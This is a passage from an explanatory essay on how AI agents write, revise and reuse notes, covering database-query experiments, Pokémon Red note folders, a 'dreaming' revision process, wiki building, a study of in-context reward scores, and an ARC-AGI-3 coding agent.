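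A Chinese account of the experiments, 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), describes how the notes changed from model to model. Sonnet 4.6 left scattered files of untested guesses about why its answers had been wrong. Opus 4.7 gathered its notes into one reference document and began to mark which facts it had checked. Sonnet 5 labelled answers as confirmed after seeing the result and wrote corrections when it had been wrong. Opus 5 was the first model to go through the whole process of recording a mistake, proposing a cause, testing it and storing a rule. In most entries, it also explained how it knew the rule was right. Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 did the same.

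The average scores of the three newest models appear in a Korean summary, *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026). The last column applies CL-Bench's formula to them:

| Model | Without notes | With notes | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.564 | about 0.82 | about 60% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 0.644 | 0.833 | 53% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.655 | 0.838 | 53% |

If every answer were correct, Opus 5.5's scores would mean that notes cut its exploratory queries from about five per question to between two and three, which is a large drop. These models can clearly learn from what they write.

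The two newest models gained less from notes than Opus 5 did because they started higher, and all three reached about the same score with notes. That score may be close to the practical limit, since most questions probably require at least one query to look up the answer. The task can therefore distinguish good note-takers from bad ones but may no longer rank the good ones.

The questions were new but all used the same database, so each was a fresh instance of the same task, in the terms used earlier. A rule that electronics prices are in cents saves queries here but would be wrong in another company's database. Testing a guess before storing it would help almost anywhere, but Opus 5 already did this on the first question, having learned it in training and not from the notes. The improvement from Sonnet 4.6 to Opus 5 is therefore also evidence that using external memory well depends on the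 weights, as the experiments that trained models to write and read notes suggest.

### Instructions about what to record

The older models needed more help using their notes. Sonnet 4.6 read its notes before answering less than half the time, while Sonnet 5 did so about nine times in ten. When Anthropic told Sonnet 4.6 to read its notes first and then explicitly test its guesses, its score nearly doubled. Some of the apparent limit of stored lessons therefore came from the model not reading them, which a single instruction could largely correct.

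Specific rules could also do harm. Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 did well when Anthropic told them only that they had a memory folder. When it told them to record only failures, they lost most of the benefit of notes, probably because the most useful facts about a database often come from queries that worked. An agent that finds the right price column on its first try has no failure to record, so it has to find the column again later. Zhao and colleagues also found that agents learned less from failures than from successes, although their tasks were much harder for the agents. Anthropic now gives its leading models brief guidance about when to write a note and leaves most of the judgment to them.

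### Pokémon Red

The most striking difference in note-taking came from the video game Pokémon Red, in which a player explores a map, battles other trainers and earns badges. Anthropic gave each model a folder for notes and compared the folders after about 10,000 steps:

| Model | Files | Folders | Badges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 3.7 | 413 | 225 | 1 |
| Fable 5 | 10 | 2 | 4 |

Some reports count nine files for Fable 5 because they exclude the top-level file, which held its current goals and its rules for using the folder.

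Sonnet 3.7 created a file for every battle, item and character it met. These records went out of date as the game changed, and the model spent more and more of its time managing them. At one point it started a fourth main folder, then created six files and deleted nine over 17 steps without making a move in the game. Fable 5 wrote down plans, routes and rules, and left out anything the screen already showed, such as its money and position. *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) draws on this example to advise developers to store what an agent would find hard to rediscover.

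These results do not show how much the notes contributed to the badges. Sonnet 3.7 is a much older model and probably worse at every part of the game, and the comparison includes no run of Fable 5 without notes. Some of Fable 5's rules were also doubtful. After failing seven times to catch a Magikarp, one of the easiest creatures in the game to catch, it changed the timing of its button presses, succeeded, and recorded the new timing as a remedy for repeated failures. One catch after a run of bad luck is weak evidence that the timing helped, so even a strong model can store a coincidence as a lesson.

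### Revising notes between sessions

A model has to decide what to write in its notes before it knows what it will need, so Anthropic added a separate process called dreaming. In this process, the model later compares its notes with the transcripts of earlier sessions, corrects mistakes and reorganises the files. The name refers to the replay of memories during sleep, which is central to complementary learning systems theory. In that theory, replay changes the slow learning system, but dreaming changes only Claude's notes, not its weights.

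In one run of Pokémon Red, Claude had to cross Mount Moon, a cave with its entrance in the west and its exit in the east. It wrote down that a nearby building was on the eastern side, when it was on the western side, so Claude believed it had already crossed the mountain. It fell down a one-way slope three times, retreated to an earlier town and never reached the next city. Anthropic then ran the dreaming process on the folder that contained the mistake. Claude found that the note contradicted the transcript and corrected the note. In the next run, it went back through the mountain and reached the city.

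This example clearly shows a false note causing a failure, but it is only one case, and the agent returned to the same mountain. The old transcript could settle the question because the building had not moved. Like WikiTrace's links, the transcript could not have shown that a note had since become false.

Dreaming can also produce a wiki, a set of linked pages about a large body of material. Anthropic tried this on about 350,000 files from Stainless, a software company it had bought. Over 128 sessions, agents running on Opus 5 wrote pages, merged duplicates and checked claims against the files. Anthropic then scored answers to 25 questions against a list of criteria:

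| What the agent could use | Criteria met |
|---|---|
| Wiki after 2 sessions | 13% |
| Wiki after 128 sessions | 48% |
| Search of the original files | 53% |
| Search and the best wiki | 61% |

On its own, the wiki was less useful than ordinary search, but it improved the answers when the agent had both. It also saved about 20,000 tokens per question. In a separate test with 24 questions about company mergers, most of which required information from several documents, an agent that consulted a wiki scored 87%, against 73% for one that only searched. The wiki made no clear difference when a single document usually contained the answer. In one case the agent turned ten documents into 68 pages that were 1.8 times as long as the originals.

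The questions in these tests were new, but they were about the same files the agents had used to build the wiki. The tests show that a strong model can organise a large collection well. A wiki of company documents also contains little advice about how to work, so it is a weak test of whether lessons transfer. Anthropic did not report testing notes from one task on a different one, whether with the database, the game or the documents.

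### Copying an attempt without learning from its score

A model may score better after reading its past attempts without having learned which of them were good. Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* by giving models their past attempts with false scores.

The experiment used short programming problems from two benchmarks, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, where an attempt's score is the share of tests the program passes. For each problem, a model read five earlier attempts at that same problem and then tried again. The attempts stayed the same in every condition, but their scores were true, random or flipped, so that a program that passed 90% of its tests would have a flipped score of 10%. If a model learns from the scores as reinforcement learning does, its new attempt should be better with true scores and worse with flipped ones.

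Six models each tried 30 problems from each benchmark, which gave 360 combinations of a model and a problem:

| Result | Combinations |
|---|---|
| Past attempts with true scores did not help | 213 |
| They helped, but random or flipped scores worked at least as well | 133 |
| They helped, and true scores worked best | 14 |

True scores therefore mattered in only 3.9% of combinations. That figure is less informative than it looks, because it counts ties as evidence against the scores. Past attempts helped in 147 combinations. If the scores had no effect and there were no ties, the true scores would still come first by chance in about a third of these, or 49. They came first in only 14, so there must have been many ties, and a problem on which a model does equally well in every condition cannot be used to tell whether the scores matter.

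Past attempts helped GPT-5 mini on 39 of its 60 problems and the smaller Qwen3 4B on only 10, but including the attempts' true scores worked best on just two problems for each model. The more capable model gained more from seeing earlier attempts, but made no more use of how well they had scored.

Kwon and colleagues also measured copying directly. They gave Qwen3.5-9B ten stored attempts at a problem and counted how often its new program matched one of them:

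| What the model read besides the problem | New programs matching a stored attempt |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.3% |
| The attempts without scores | 34.3% |
| The attempts with true scores | 30.5% |
| The attempts, all labelled as failures | about 27% |
| The attempts with true scores and an instruction to try something different | about 30% |
| A written summary of what had gone wrong | about 12% |

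The first row shows how often programs matched by coincidence. Showing the model the attempts doubled that rate, and neither low scores nor an explicit instruction did much to stop the copying. Scores shifted the model's behavior in the right direction, but only slightly. Moving the best attempt to the end of the list had a much larger effect, raising how often the model copied it from 3.0% to 13.2%.

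This is a good reason not to fill a store with raw failures and expect the agent to avoid them. It is weaker evidence about written lessons. A summary of the mistakes stopped the copying, as the last row shows, although the researchers did not report whether the new programs were any better. The models were also small or mid-sized, and they were retrying the same problem. In a smaller test on MBPP+, attempts at a different problem were much less useful, averaging 0.122 compared with 0.250 for attempts at the same one.

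### A guess filed as a fact, and a rule kept as code

Another weakness of stored text is that a guess and a tested rule can look the same. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (Wu, Passenger and Song, 2026) reports this problem in one agent. In ARC-AGI-3, the agent sees a grid of coloured cells and can take a few actions, but it isn't told what the actions do or how to win. Each game has several levels, and a new level can change the layout, the objects and the goal. A method that wins one level may fail on the next, so the researchers treat each level as a separate task.

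Their first agent kept its memory in prose and repeatedly summarised it, compressing 2,416 entries into 106. It guessed from a bar on the screen that it had a limited number of moves, filed the guess under "CONFIRMED MECHANICS", and treated it as fact from then on. In one game, it won the first level with a theory about pushing boxes, then lost the second by relying on the same theory.

In later runs, the harness logged every action and result, and the agent wrote much of its knowledge as Python scripts. Unlike sentences, scripts can be tested by running them on the log. If the agent believes that an action moves a piece two cells to the right, it can run a script with that rule and check whether the predicted positions match the recorded ones.

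Writing a rule as code made it easier to check but did not by itself make it general. Across seven runs, the agent wrote 2,319 scripts before a change of level and abandoned 74% of them afterwards. Scripts called other scripts 630 times, but only 33 of those calls used a script from an earlier level. Most scripts contained details such as the size of the current board, which made them useless on the next one. The agent did better when it rewrote them. For example, when it wrote the simulator for the sixth level of one game, it kept five functions that described the game's rules and replaced four that described the fifth level.

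The worst mistakes came from beliefs that were true on one level and false on the next. In one game, the action that brought two markers together changed direction between levels. Testing the belief against the old log could not expose the error, because the belief had been correct there. In two runs, the agent replaced the fixed direction in its script with an input it had to supply each time. On the following level, it tried both directions and found the right one within a few actions. In a third run, the agent kept a fixed value and was wrong again. The prose notes in these runs listed the direction for each level but not the need to test it every time. They also contained old claims alongside their corrections, so the agent had to check the log to see which were true.

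An input that must be checked on each level is a good example of a lesson that carries over, because it records what to check without keeping the old answer. A sentence of prose could express the same lesson, but the agent's notes contained no such sentence, and the study did not test whether better instructions would have produced one.

More capable models seem to have reused their code better. Only the three Opus 5 runs reused any script or function unchanged in a later level, and they cleared 179 to 183 of the 183 levels. Opus 4.7 cleared 116, and the runs with the smaller Qwen3.8 27B cleared 34 to 42. But the runs also differed in their prompts and action limits, and none tested the agent without its scripts and notes. Wu and colleagues warn against attributing the differences to any single factor. For the same reason, the change from prose to code was not a controlled comparison.

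### Strong models and unfamiliar tasks

The best argument for stored lessons is that several earlier failures came from weaknesses in the models rather than from storing lessons. Newer Claude models read their notes without being told to, test their guesses, and leave out of their notes what they can easily observe again. These results don't suggest that the improvement has to be limited to familiar tasks.

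So far, notes have helped strong models much less on held-out tasks than on familiar ones, as with GPT-6 Luna in Continual-ARC and GPT-5.6 Sol in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. Sol's lessons came only from failures, and Anthropic's database results suggest that this is a poor way to use a strong model's memory.

A small gain on new tasks could mean that the notes do not generalise, or that they are redundant for a strong model. Anthropic's database task could be adapted to tell these apart. Several generations of a model would write notes on one set of databases, and each would then answer questions about a new database with different disguises, with and without its notes. The models would also exchange notes, as in Tablan and colleagues' banking experiment. If the newest model's notes helped an older model on the new database but not the newest model itself, the lessons would be general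 but redundant for the model that wrote them. If they helped neither, better note-taking would not yet have produced lessons that apply beyond the original databases.
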